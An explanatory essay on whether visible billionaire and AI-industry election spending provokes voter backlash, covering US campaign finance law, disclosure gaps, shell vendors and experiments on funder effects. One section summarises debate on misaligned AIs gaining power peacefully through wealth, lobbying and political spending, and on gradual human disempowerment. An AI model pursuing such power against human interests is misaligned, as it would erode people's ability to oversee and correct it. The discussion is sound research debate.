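# Public backlash against visibly wealth-driven political influence

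## What the backlash claim says and how US political money works

Public backlash against wealth-driven political influence is any loss of votes, customers, allies or legal freedom caused by people seeing who is paying. The subject comes up most in the United States, where donors may spend without limit on elections. Billionaires and their families spent over $2.6 billion on the 2024 federal elections, nearly a fifth of the total, according to *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy* (Fordham, 2025). The backlash claim is that such spending buys less power than its size suggests, because some people who see it vote against the donor's candidate, give to the other side, stop buying the donor's products, or press for laws that restrict the donor.

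Political scientists have spent longer studying a closely related claim. Pepper Culpepper, now at Oxford, argued in a 2011 book that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", as quoted in Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (2021). Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. Companies do well on technical rules that few people pay attention to, and they lose much of that advantage once the public takes notice. The record of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group and one of the country's top spenders on lobbying, seems to fit this pattern. According to an article in American Affairs, Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the Chamber had taken a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

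Moneyed interests can still win when the public is paying attention, though. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes how Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on an inheritance tax, after business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms and the press repeated the argument. He also thinks public attention is limited, so voters discipline policy on only a few issues. Backroom deals between companies and governments continued through a decade of populist politics.

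Culpepper's argument is about attention to an issue, while the backlash claim is about attention to the person paying. Voters can care deeply about immigration without knowing who paid for the adverts about it. The research on salience therefore makes the backlash claim more plausible but does not test it.

### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the backlash claim is that visible funding loses some votes. This is plausible, but it is little help to a donor by itself, because one who loses a few votes and wins more will keep spending.

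The strong form is that backlash grows with the spending until further spending adds nothing, which caps what visible money can buy. This requires much more than the weak form does, because beyond some level every extra dollar must lose at least as many votes as it wins. To cap a donor's power, the donor must also have no good way to hide the money or use it elsewhere. Someone could accept all the evidence for the weak form and still reasonably think the strong form is false.

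Three quantities are easy to confuse. Disapproval is the objection to money in politics that people express in polls, whether or not it changes their vote. The funding penalty is how much support a candidate loses among voters who learn of an unpopular funder, all else equal. The net effect is the votes gained from what the money buys minus the votes lost because of its source.

The reaction to the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which freed companies and unions to spend on elections, shows why a poll on the first doesn't settle the other two. In a poll that year, Fordham reports, 80% of Americans opposed the ruling, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed it strongly. In 2024, outside groups supporting the winning presidential candidate, Donald Trump, outspent his own campaign by more than two to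 one. The pollsters had not asked whether people would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked because of his donors, and many people who dislike big money presumably dislike the other party more.

Trump's 2024 win does not prove that there was no funding penalty, because he may have lost votes over his donors and won anyway. Measuring the penalty requires comparing voters who learned who was paying with similar voters who did not. Measuring the net effect also requires an estimate of how many votes the outside groups' spending won for him. If the spending gained a candidate three points and news of its source lost him one, he would be two points better off despite the penalty.

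### The rules on giving and spending

Candidates for Congress usually run first in a primary, where voters choose a party's nominee, and then in a general election against the other parties' nominees. Where one party nearly always wins the general election, that party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, often with far fewer people voting.

Federal law limits what anyone may give directly to a candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, lists the 2025–2026 limits on its *Contribution limits* page. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. The primary and the general count as separate elections, so one person can give a candidate up to $7,000 across both. A political action committee, or PAC, collects money from many people and passes it on to candidates. It may take up to $5,000 a year from an individual, and a PAC that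 qualifies as "multicandidate" may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. People who complain about billionaires buying elections have larger sums in mind.

The large sums go into independent expenditures, which pay for adverts or other material for or against a candidate without coordinating with that candidate's campaign. *Citizens United* began when a nonprofit of that name wanted to use corporate money to promote a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that restrictions on independent expenditures by corporations violated the First Amendment, and the ruling freed unions as well. Later in 2010, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* and struck down the limits on donations to groups that make only independent expenditures. This second decision created the super PAC, a committee that may raise and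 spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, provided it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Fordham notes that over 80% of what billionaires spent in the 2024 cycle went through channels that the law did not allow before *Citizens United*.

The separation between candidate and super PAC can be thin. In the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas, both John Cornyn and Ken Paxton set up fundraising committees that split each donation between several recipients, including the super PACs backing them, according to a briefing from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter rules (Petry 2026, *Money in Politics Roundup*). The FEC has permitted such arrangements since 2024. The formal separation still matters for backlash, because a candidate attacked over a donor can truthfully answer that he does not control the super PAC's money.

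The Supreme Court loosened the rules further on June 30, 2026, when it struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates in *NRSC v. FEC*. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court reasoned that campaign money may be restricted only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and that only a contribution in exchange for an official act counts as corruption. A donor's "undue influence" is not a permissible ground. The limits on direct contributions to candidates and the disclosure rules survived. US law therefore sets practically no ceiling on election spending by a very rich donor who stays independent of the campaigns. Any ceiling would have to come from somewhere else, and voters are an obvious possibility.

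### What donors have to reveal, and when

In *Citizens United*, the justices also held, by eight votes to one, that the government can require political spenders to name their donors, reasoning that voters should be able to "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". The 2010 ruling therefore depends on something like the backlash mechanism. Donors may spend what they want, and voters are supposed to discount the message once they know who paid for it.

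The rules provide only part of that information. Up to the 20th day before an election, a super PAC must file a report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, and after that day within 24 hours once they reach $1,000, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. These reports show which committee spent the money and on which candidate. Committees name their donors in periodic reports on a slower schedule, so a committee that raises its money late enough doesn't have to name anyone until after election day.

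In Kentucky in 2026, according to Petry, a new super PAC called Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million in the final weeks of a Republican primary to support Representative Thomas Massie, who lost, and its first donor report was not due until after the vote. Even that report may not have revealed the real donors. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that an entity called Tamarack Aspen had served as a front for them. The group's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* concludes that Kentucky voters still do not know who spent the money.

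Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. Most of it runs through nonprofits, usually organized under section 501(c)(4) or 501(c)(6) of the tax code, that may take part in elections without naming their donors. By Petry's count, such nonprofits and shell companies spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in the 2024 cycle, nearly double the 2020 record. A nonprofit can buy adverts itself or give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as its donor without showing who funded the nonprofit. An analysis by the news outlet Sludge, published in The Nation (2026), found that more than 130 nonprofits had moved at least $642 million this way by late August 2026. Groups that do not disclose their donors supplied nearly one in five dollars given to super PACs in 2024, up from roughly one in a hundred in 2012.

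This limits what election results can show about backlash. If a candidate with secret backers wins, the result doesn't show how voters would have responded had they known about the backers.

### AI-industry money and AI-held money

AI-industry money is political spending by AI companies, their executives and their investors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million already given to industry-linked super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. People decide how to use this money, and it is legally no different from oil or cryptocurrency money.

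AI-held money would be funds whose political use an AI system itself decides. For now this is mostly hypothetical. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own or transfer assets. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) adds that an AI cannot set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee the corporation's management, though it might in theory create a limited liability company or a partnership with no human members.

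Money is AI-held if an AI decides how to use it, even if someone else legally owns it. If a company gave its political budget to an AI agent and its managers approved whatever the agent proposed, the AI would be choosing how to spend the money, though every FEC form would name the company. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* similarly says that, for property in general, the line between managing someone else's assets and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". It also asks whether AI systems could together hold enough property to affect political outcomes.

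Nearly everything researchers know about backlash concerns human donors and companies. This evidence applies fairly directly to money from the AI industry, but it is much less clear whether it applies to an AI that is itself the donor. Voters could be more or less hostile to an AI donor than to a person or company.

### Why the question matters for AI

Some writers think an AI would have better options than seizing power by force or deception, which is the subject of much of the writing on AI risk. In a July 2024 Alignment Forum comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Matthew Barnett wrote that an AI whose goals differ from ours could argue for the right to own its labour, sell its services and build up wealth and power lawfully. War is expensive, other AIs and humans would fight back, and an AI that tried to take over and failed could be shut down.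 Even an AI that could take over easily might therefore do better by getting very rich within a system of "compromise, trade, and law".

The case looks stronger for AIs with modest goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In one worked example, the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it. It cooperates for about $394 in total, or roughly 10 cents a day. The scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain its rebellion would succeed. Under the proposal, AIs could spend their pay on anything that passed some vetting, which could include politics. An AI could not buy television adverts with ten cents a day,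 but the paper recommends paying well above the minimum, and there could be a great many AIs.

Katja Grace points out in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) that AIs trying to shift human values a little, by persuasion or publicity, are much more visible than AIs lying in wait. People can only resist influence they can see, so backlash could have some effect on AIs that promote their values openly.

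Lawful influence would not necessarily be safe. Replying to Barnett, Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined AIs that gain control peacefully, decide that humans use too many resources, and then reduce human rights and the human population by legitimate means. In another reply, AIs lobby legally for permission to run factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett conceded that his argument about the drawbacks of violence did not address a peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily, though he thought this would be much better than a violent takeover and "not very bad" in itself.

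For anyone worried about the peaceful route, public resistance is one of the few limits that could apply to an AI that breaks no laws. *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects the safeguards against some kinds of disempowerment to be political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are less confident in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken voting and consumer choice as means of control. If they are right, public resistance might weaken while AI wealth is growing.

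## Whether voters find out who is paying

Voters can penalize a candidate for a donor only if they know about the donor. Suppose a candidate's support falls by five points among voters who learn of a donor, and one voter in ten learns of the donor before voting. The candidate then loses half a point overall, which many campaigns would accept in exchange for a few million dollars of advertising. The number of voters who find out in time therefore matters as much as how strongly they react, and donors have a good deal of control over that number.

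### From the donor to the voter

The main donors to Leading the Future, the biggest super PAC network in the AI industry, are on record. The network backs candidates who oppose regulating AI. Campaign Legal Center (2026), in a complaint to the FEC, lists their donations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Anyone can look up these donations on the FEC's website.

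Voters mostly see adverts from committees other than Leading the Future, though. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Of this, $20 million went to Think Big, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and another $20 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans. Someone who looks up Think Big's donors finds Leading the Future, and must then look up Leading the Future's donors to find Brockman.

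The advert itself gives less information about who is paying than the filings do. The standard federal sponsor line names the committee that paid, but not its donors, and states that no candidate authorised the advert. "Paid for by Think Big" is accurate but presumably means nothing to most people who read it. Massachusetts requires outside groups in state elections to list their top five donors in the advert.

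The quick spending reports don't show voters who is paying. In August 2026 Think Big (2026) reported paying $195,000 for digital advertising and about $57,000 in placement fees in a Massachusetts House race. The entries name the company that received the money but no donor. To learn who the donor is, a voter has to come across an article by a journalist who has connected the filings, or see adverts bought by an opponent who learned the donor's identity in time to use it.

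Money that passes through a nonprofit is harder to trace to its donors. Koltai reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind a rival network that favours AI safety rules, has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. It has passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Anthropic announced its giving voluntarily, but the nonprofit's spokesperson told The Intercept (*Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?*, 2026) that it does not intend to name its other donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given the nonprofit millions on condition that none of it is spent on elections. This makes it even harder to tell whose money paid for a given advert.

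Other intermediaries are more obscure. A group called Americans 4 Security Inc. gave more than $3 million to super PACs in 2024, according to a complaint from the watchdog CREW (2026). CREW argues that the group does so much political work that it should have been filing its own reports.

Disclosing donors late does as much damage as not naming them. Kentucky 4th PAC, in the Massie race, was a "pop-up" super PAC, one that starts up shortly before a vote. NOTUS's *Watchdog Files Federal Complaint Over Liberal-Backing Super PAC With Republican Ties* reports that another spent more than $2 million supporting Democrats in primaries in Pennsylvania, Nebraska and Texas without disclosing its donors. Democratic primary voters would probably have liked to know about its Republican ties, which they could find in news reports but not in the adverts.

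### Experiments on who sponsors an advert

Researchers have tested how this missing information affects voters, mostly with attack adverts. Brooks (2012) describes an experiment that she and Michael Murov ran on a large national sample of American adults, comparing attack adverts from a candidate with attack adverts from an independent group. The adverts were equally persuasive whoever sponsored them, but people penalised a candidate for sponsoring an attack. When an outside group attacks a candidate's rival, the candidate therefore benefits without the usual penalty.

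Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without consequence?*, found much the same in three experiments that randomly assigned people to see a negative advert identical except for its sponsor. Candidates did better when their party ran the attack than when they ran it themselves, and better still when an outside group did. They could benefit without viewers liking or trusting the group, presumably because viewers did not hold the candidate responsible for its attack.

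Naming the donors removes some of the advantage that unknown groups' attack adverts have over candidates' own. Dowling and Wichowsky (*Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, 2013) varied how much people learned about the interests behind an unknown group's attack advert, and in what format. Participants supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who the donors were. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, 2015) gave some participants the donor information in a news report and others in the advert itself. The unknown group's attack was more effective than the candidate's without disclosure, but only equally effective with it.

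Ridout and his co-authors also varied whether the group's money came from small donors or large ones. Disclosure did not give small-donor groups any advantage over large-donor groups. This does not fit the backlash claim well, because a reaction against wealth should have favored the small-donor groups. Perhaps any information about donors reminds viewers that somebody paid for the message, and they discount it a little for that reason. Disclosure would then still weaken the message, but that would have little to do with how rich the donor is.

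The most detailed results come from Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, who recruited 2,020 people online at 40 cents each. Participants read about an invented state senate race between Mike Erickson, the incumbent, and James Cook, and rated both men on a five-point scale. They then watched a professionally made advert attacking Erickson, with a sponsor line that varied at random, and rated the candidates again. The paper reports five versions:

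- no sponsor line at all
- the standard line, naming an invented group called USA Forward
- the standard line plus a statement that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors"
- a line listing the group's top donors, two people and two companies who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each
- a line stating that Cook had paid for and approved the advert.

The attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than a full point in every version, and only 16% of participants ended up preferring him. The standard line made no detectable difference compared with no line. The attack hurt Erickson least when Cook sponsored the advert. He also did somewhat better when participants saw the top donors, but on voting intention this version differed significantly only from the one in which the group admitted keeping its donors secret.

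This experiment gives only tentative evidence that naming donors has an effect, though the result is in the same direction as those from 2013 and 2015. The three studies are not very independent of each other, since an overlapping group of researchers ran them, mostly with the same pool of paid online participants. The advert also mentioned "special interests", which may have made all participants think of outside money, whichever sponsor line they saw, and so reduced the differences between groups. An invented donor, Ted Clayton, giving $3 million is also a weaker cue than a billionaire whom viewers already dislike. On the other hand, participants watched a single advert without distractions and answered questions straight afterwards, so they gave the sponsor line far more attention than it gets on television.

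Neutral names seem to help groups that would otherwise lack credibility. Lesenyie (2016), in *Reading the Fine Print?*, ran randomised experiments with adverts about ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly. When the adverts carried the usual line naming their sponsor, unknown groups were as persuasive as well-known credible ones, and a name like "Citizens for Safety" could mislead people about who was speaking. When participants could see that the sponsor was not credible, a significant number rejected its argument. Moving the line from the last five seconds of the advert to the first five did not help people remember the sponsor.

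There is less evidence from real elections. In a count of 2014 state races cited by Dowling and colleagues, nonprofits that hid their donors were on the winning side 63% of the time, compared with just under half for independent groups as a whole. The secretive groups may simply have picked easier races. Wood and Spencer compared state disclosure laws and found weak evidence that strict ones reduce the number of attack adverts.

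These experiments measure how much of an attack's effect remains after disclosure, which is different from the funding penalty. In them, disclosure removes a modest part of that effect. USA Forward's advert still did most of its damage when it listed its millionaire donors on screen, so a donor who had to be named would probably still find such an advert worth buying.

### How donors make themselves harder to see

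The easiest way for funders to avoid a backlash is to run adverts about something else. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns in the 2026 midterms and found that adverts paid for by the AI networks often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's money paid for adverts in which Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs on the Anthropic-funded side also ran adverts that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

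The Texas Tribune found the same thing in Texas, where AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates by the spring. American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting Gober in his primary. One of its adverts came no closer to the subject of AI than a reference to technology investment that would "defeat China". Another promised that Jessica Steinmann, a Republican near Houston, would promote "American innovation".

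Any group that wants its candidate to win will advertise on whatever moves voters, and few Republican primary voters in Texas were choosing a congressman on AI policy, so this isn't necessarily concealment. But whatever the motive, an advert about Trump is less likely than one about AI to make voters wonder who paid for it.

Using separate super PACs for each party hides the fact that the same donors are paying both sides. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, set the pattern with one affiliate for Republicans (Defend American Jobs) and one for Democrats (Protect Progress). Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center who used to work in the FEC's enforcement division, told The Intercept that groups do this because Republican voters will not trust a super PAC that also supports Democrats, and vice versa. Nida Allam lost a House primary in North Carolina by one percentage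 point after Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million supporting her opponent. She thinks the Anthropic-backed network split itself up to avoid attacks over Republican money. The network's spokesperson replied that the nonprofit did not set up the super PACs and that they operate independently.

The split also exists because some donors will give to only one party. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and Democratic donor, gave to Think Big but not to Leading the Future. A similar split at Fairshake didn't stop him from objecting to what the other arm was doing. Conway, who follows politics much more closely than most voters do, had earlier given to Fairshake's Democratic arm but broke with the network in 2024 because it spent so heavily for a Republican Senate candidate in Ohio.

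The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group that has become unpopular among Democrats, openly runs a super PAC called United Democracy Project. Before the Illinois primaries in March 2026, three new super PACs appeared: Elect Chicago Women, Affordable Chicago Now and Chicago Progressive Partnership. They started so late that they did not have to name their donors until the voting was over. According to The Intercept, the filings then showed that United Democracy Project had given money to the first two, and that Elect Chicago Women had passed $1 million on to Chicago Progressive Partnership.

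In one House race, Chicago Progressive Partnership advertised for a pro-Palestinian candidate, apparently to draw votes from Kat Abughazaleh, another critic of Israel, who lost. Voters who knew that AIPAC's super PAC was among the group's funders would have had good reason to wonder why the PAC was helping a pro-Palestinian candidate.

Two months later, a group called the Center for Democratic Priorities bought $5 million of television adverts in Michigan for Haley Stevens, AIPAC's preferred candidate in the Democratic Senate primary. The group had no record in Michigan politics, and its founders had incorporated it in Delaware seven months earlier. If it was a super PAC, it did not have to name any donors until July 15. People online noticed that the group had bought the adverts through a consulting firm that United Democracy Project also used. AIPAC denied paying for them.

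In both states, the early clue was a vendor. Before the filings came out, reporters in Illinois had also built a circumstantial case against AIPAC by spotting consultants and suppliers it had used elsewhere. That makes the Delaware companies in the Leading the Future network more interesting than they first appear.

Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint concerns two of these companies, Summit Ridge Media Group and Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94% of its spending to Summit Ridge, and Think Big had paid 97% to Lantern. Both companies were formed on October 30, 2025, and use mailbox centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website, and neither seems to have any client outside the network. Together they had billed for polling, research, television and digital adverts, text messages, consulting and even banking fees, an odd range for firms a few months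 old. The complaint alleges that they are shells that pass the money on to the real suppliers.

The sum was then a little over $10.5 million. By late October it had grown to $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting for The Intercept.

The companies obscure who received the money, but the donors are on record, so this is not dark money. Ports suggested that the suppliers may not want the public to know they work for these super PACs. If so, that is a small sign of backlash, since the consultants would be worrying about their other clients. Hiding suppliers also makes it harder to catch a super PAC that is illegally coordinating with a campaign through a shared consultant. If a group with secret donors copied the arrangement, reporters would lose the clue that pointed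 them to AIPAC in Illinois.

The law on unreported subcontractors is unsettled. In 1983 the FEC decided that a campaign need not list its media firm's subcontractors, provided the firm was a separate business that negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The FEC has punished arrangements that were plainly shams. In a 2002 settlement, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate, admitted routing payments through his media firm to hide his use of a phone-bank company with links to David Duke, a white supremacist. But in 2022 three commissioners read the rule narrowly and voted to dismiss a complaint about unreported subcontractors. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and in October 2026 the FEC had too few members to act on the complaint against the group.

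Leading the Future has a nonprofit too, called Build American AI. The complaint cites press reports that the nonprofit is spending large undisclosed sums to shape public opinion and paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. A viewer who hears about AI from an influencer may not know to look for a political funder.

### Whether hiding turns into a scandal

There isn't much evidence that hiding a donation backfires, though donors could reasonably worry that it will. If people mind secret money more than money with a name on it, all these methods only delay the backlash, and a donor whom reporters expose will face a worse one than a donor who was open from the start.

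The USA Forward experiment came close to testing this directly, because one version of the advert stated outright that the group kept its donors secret. That statement generally failed to blunt the attack, and Erickson did significantly worse with it than when participants saw a list of millionaires and companies. On this evidence, a group is better off admitting that it hides its donors than naming them. Dowling and colleagues suggest that the wording may have been too subtle for viewers to notice, and they take the 2013 experiment as a sign that telling people about secrecy can damage a group's credibility. A news story about a shell company would be less subtle than a sponsor line, but it would reach fewer of the people who saw the advert.

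Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) covered the Delaware complaint the day after Campaign Legal Center filed it, so the arrangement was public from early May. Think Big was still paying Lantern in August, and the total paid through the two companies had more than tripled by late October. If the exposure had been hurting the network much, it could have started naming its suppliers at any time. But its donors were already public, so there was no hidden funder to reveal, and a dispute over who bought the airtime was never likely to interest many voters.

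AIPAC is a better test because in its case the donor was hidden. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) found that hundreds of candidates were still taking money from AIPAC and its super PAC in October 2026, seven months after the Illinois primaries, and that its candidates won more often than not. A group that backs many safe incumbents will have a good win rate even if its money loses them some votes, so these results don't rule out a backlash. But exposure had not driven AIPAC out of politics or scared off most of the politicians it supports.

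The Illinois results are ambiguous. Daniel Biss beat Abughazaleh despite opposition from Elect Chicago Women. Some voters may have supported him because they had heard the suspicions about AIPAC, but he may equally have won for ordinary reasons. The filings that settled the matter came too late to affect the vote.

Exposure seems to have changed how people treat the next anonymous group. When an unknown organization ran $5 million of adverts in Michigan in May, people suspected AIPAC within weeks, and AIPAC denied involvement. Once a donor has been caught hiding, opponents will probably blame him for later anonymous money, including money that isn't his.

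## How much voters mark down a candidate when they know the funder

Americans of both parties tell pollsters they object to big money in politics. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in January 2026 for American Promise, a group that campaigns for limits on political spending. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that the influence of money threatens US elections, and 10% thought individuals and organisations should be able to spend unlimited sums. In a poll that Politico (2026) published in May, 72% said there was too much money in politics and 5% disagreed.

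The parties differ more when the question mentions billionaires. The table below also draws on two polls from late 2025. Consortium News' *Most US Voters Say Rich Have Too Much Influence in Elections* describes the first, a YouGov survey of registered voters for the watchdog Issue One. *Americans Are Not Happy with Billionaires Trying to Buy Elections* gives the party figures for the second, a Washington Post–Ipsos poll.

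| Share who agree (%) | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in politics threatens elections | Ipsos | 89 | 79 | 76 |
| Large donors make it harder for ordinary people to be heard | Ipsos | 86 | 81 | 76 |
| Very concerned about money in politics | Ipsos | 67 | 52 | 30 |
| Disagree with *Citizens United* | YouGov | 73 | 61 | 53 |
| Billionaires have too much influence | Politico | 75 (Harris voters) | – | 55 (Trump voters) |
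| Billionaires' election spending is bad | Washington Post–Ipsos | 75 | 60 | 42 |

Democrats and Republicans are 13 points apart on whether money threatens elections, but 33 points apart on whether billionaires' election spending is bad. The second gap is probably wider because billionaires mostly fund Republicans, so a Republican can dislike money in politics without minding the billionaires who support his side. The 100 richest Americans gave about 80% of their 2024 election money to Republicans, a Washington Post reporter told Desjardins and Jackson of PBS.

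These answers don't show whether anyone would change their vote. Most people seem to care more about other issues: in the YouGov poll, money in politics ranked behind eight of them, including inflation, immigration and crime. The sponsors of such polls, who choose the questions, also tend to be groups that want tighter rules.

Voters already have a low opinion of politicians, which may also limit how far they mark down a candidate when they learn about a donor. Of 2,000 registered voters in the Brennan Center's *Corruption Survey* (2026), 56% said that most or all government officials put billionaires and big corporations ahead of the public. Someone who already believes this learns little from hearing that another candidate has a rich backer. People also judge a politician they know less harshly. In the same survey, 85% called Congress corrupt, but only 52% said so of their own representative.

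### Experiments that vary where the money comes from

Researchers measure the funding penalty by describing a candidate to many people, varying only the source of his money, and comparing the answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* (Dowling and Miller, 2017) reports two such experiments.

Dowling and Miller ran the first experiment in October 2010 as part of a national election survey, and analysed 756 people's answers. Each person read a few lines about an unnamed man running for an open seat in Congress as a political outsider, including which of four kinds of money paid for most of his campaign. In some versions he was a Democrat, in others a Republican, and in the rest his party wasn't given. People then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100. The averages come from the paper's supplementary tables.

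| Main source of the candidate's money | All respondents | Candidate of their own party | Candidate of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual citizens | 53 | 74 | 33 |
| Individual citizens and interest groups | 45 | 68 | 26 |
| Money he inherited | 49 | 60 | 35 |
| Money he made in the private sector | 51 | 70 | 23 |

The candidate lost about 8 points when interest groups were added to individual citizens as funders. The margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, so the true penalty could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

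Party mattered far more than funding. A candidate funded only by citizens scored 74 among people in his own party and 33 among people in the other, a gap of 41 points. With interest-group money, he still scored 68 in his own party. In a general election, punishing a candidate for his donors usually means helping the other party, and judging by these scores, few people would want to do that. In a primary, the alternative belongs to the same party, so a penalty of this size is much more likely to change the result.

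For the second experiment, in early 2012, Dowling and Miller recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the country overall. The candidate had now raised $1.3 million. One group read that $700,000 of it came from interest groups, a second that it came from individual citizens, a third that it came from the candidate himself, and a fourth that he had a mixture of all three. A fifth group read nothing about the source of the money. That group is the most useful comparison, because most voters in a real election know nothing about a candidate's donors.

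The 1,463 respondents in the analysis gave their voting intention on a scale from −3 to +3. Those who read nothing about the candidate's funding averaged 0.18. Those who read about funding from interest groups averaged −0.27, which is 0.45 points lower, or about a third of a standard deviation. Those who read about funding from individual citizens averaged 0.32, which is too close to 0.18 to count as a gain.

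The penalty was 0.34 among people who shared the candidate's party and 0.62 among those who supported the other party. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the average overstates the damage, because the candidate loses most among people who were unlikely to vote for him anyway.

Voters did not mark down a candidate who paid for most of his own campaign, who averaged 0.34. This suggests that they don't react against wealth itself. They seem to object to a candidate owing something to somebody else, which a rich man who spends his own money avoids. However, $700,000 is a lot less than a billionaire can spend. How the candidate got rich may matter too. In the 2010 experiment, people thought better of a candidate from their own party if he had earned his money than if he had inherited it.

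The candidate's promise to change Washington might have inflated the penalty, because interest-group money makes such a promise look hypocritical. Dowling and Miller checked this in 2014 with 811 more participants, half of whom read a version without the promise. The penalty for interest-group funding, compared with citizen funding, tended to be smaller in that version, but not by enough to rule out chance.

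### Experiments on refusing PAC money

Jenkins and Landgrave's *Do candidates benefit from rejecting PAC contributions?* tested how voters respond when a candidate rejects PAC money, in the 2020 round of the same national survey that Dowling and Miller had used. The plan of analysis was registered in advance. People were more willing to vote for, donate to and trust a candidate who rejected PAC money. Jenkins and Landgrave were surprised to find no sign that the effect depended on the respondent's party.

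Landgrave, a political scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, later published a paper on the same question in *Research and Politics*, with Aubree Hardesty among his co-authors. CU Boulder's *Voters' dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines* reports the same bipartisan result and mentions that one co-author had written an earlier paper on what happens to candidates who reject PAC money, a description that fits Jenkins. The new paper is therefore probably the published version of the 2020 experiment, so I wouldn't count the two as independent confirmations.

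Landgrave says that voters put about as much weight on a candidate's stance on PAC money as on gun control. That would make the penalty very large, but the comparison may overstate how much voters care about PAC money. Nearly everyone leans the same way on PAC money, while gun control divides people, so any position on it wins some voters and loses others. The average effect of gun control can therefore be small even when many people care intensely. Unless the researchers analyzed supporters and opponents of gun control separately, equal average effects would not mean that voters care equally about both issues.

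Dudley and Neff (2025), in *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, found smaller benefits, and only for some candidates. In February 2021 they showed 1,666 Mechanical Turk workers a profile of a fictional candidate in their own party's presidential primary. One line of the profile listed either $9,446,128 in PAC money or "Refused PAC Funds", and the photograph showed a Black or white man or woman. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements, including that the candidate was ethical, cared more about donors than voters, or could win the primary.

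On average, refusing PAC money improved all six ratings, but most of the gains were small. People still saw candidates who took the money as ethical and not corrupt, though slightly less so than those who refused it. Taking PAC money also made a candidate look less capable of winning, the opposite of what Dudley and Neff had expected. They conclude that a candidate who refuses PAC money gives up a valuable resource and gets little in return.

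The white woman gained on all six ratings when she refused PAC money, and the white man gained on all except corruption. The Black man looked less corrupt and less attached to donors when he refused, but his other ratings did not improve. Refusing made no significant difference to any of the Black woman's ratings. The Black candidates who took PAC money often did better than the white candidates who took it, so they had less to gain by refusing. Dudley and Neff suggest that PAC money may make Black candidates seem more legitimate, or that people already thought so well of them that refusing could not raise their ratings further.

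The result about race needs replication before a campaign relies on it. Only about 200 people saw each profile, and Dudley and Neff did not register their analysis in advance. They used stock photographs, so people may have been reacting to a particular face. They also did not ask how anyone would vote, so the experiment measures a candidate's reputation rather than the funding penalty itself.

### What voters infer from the funder

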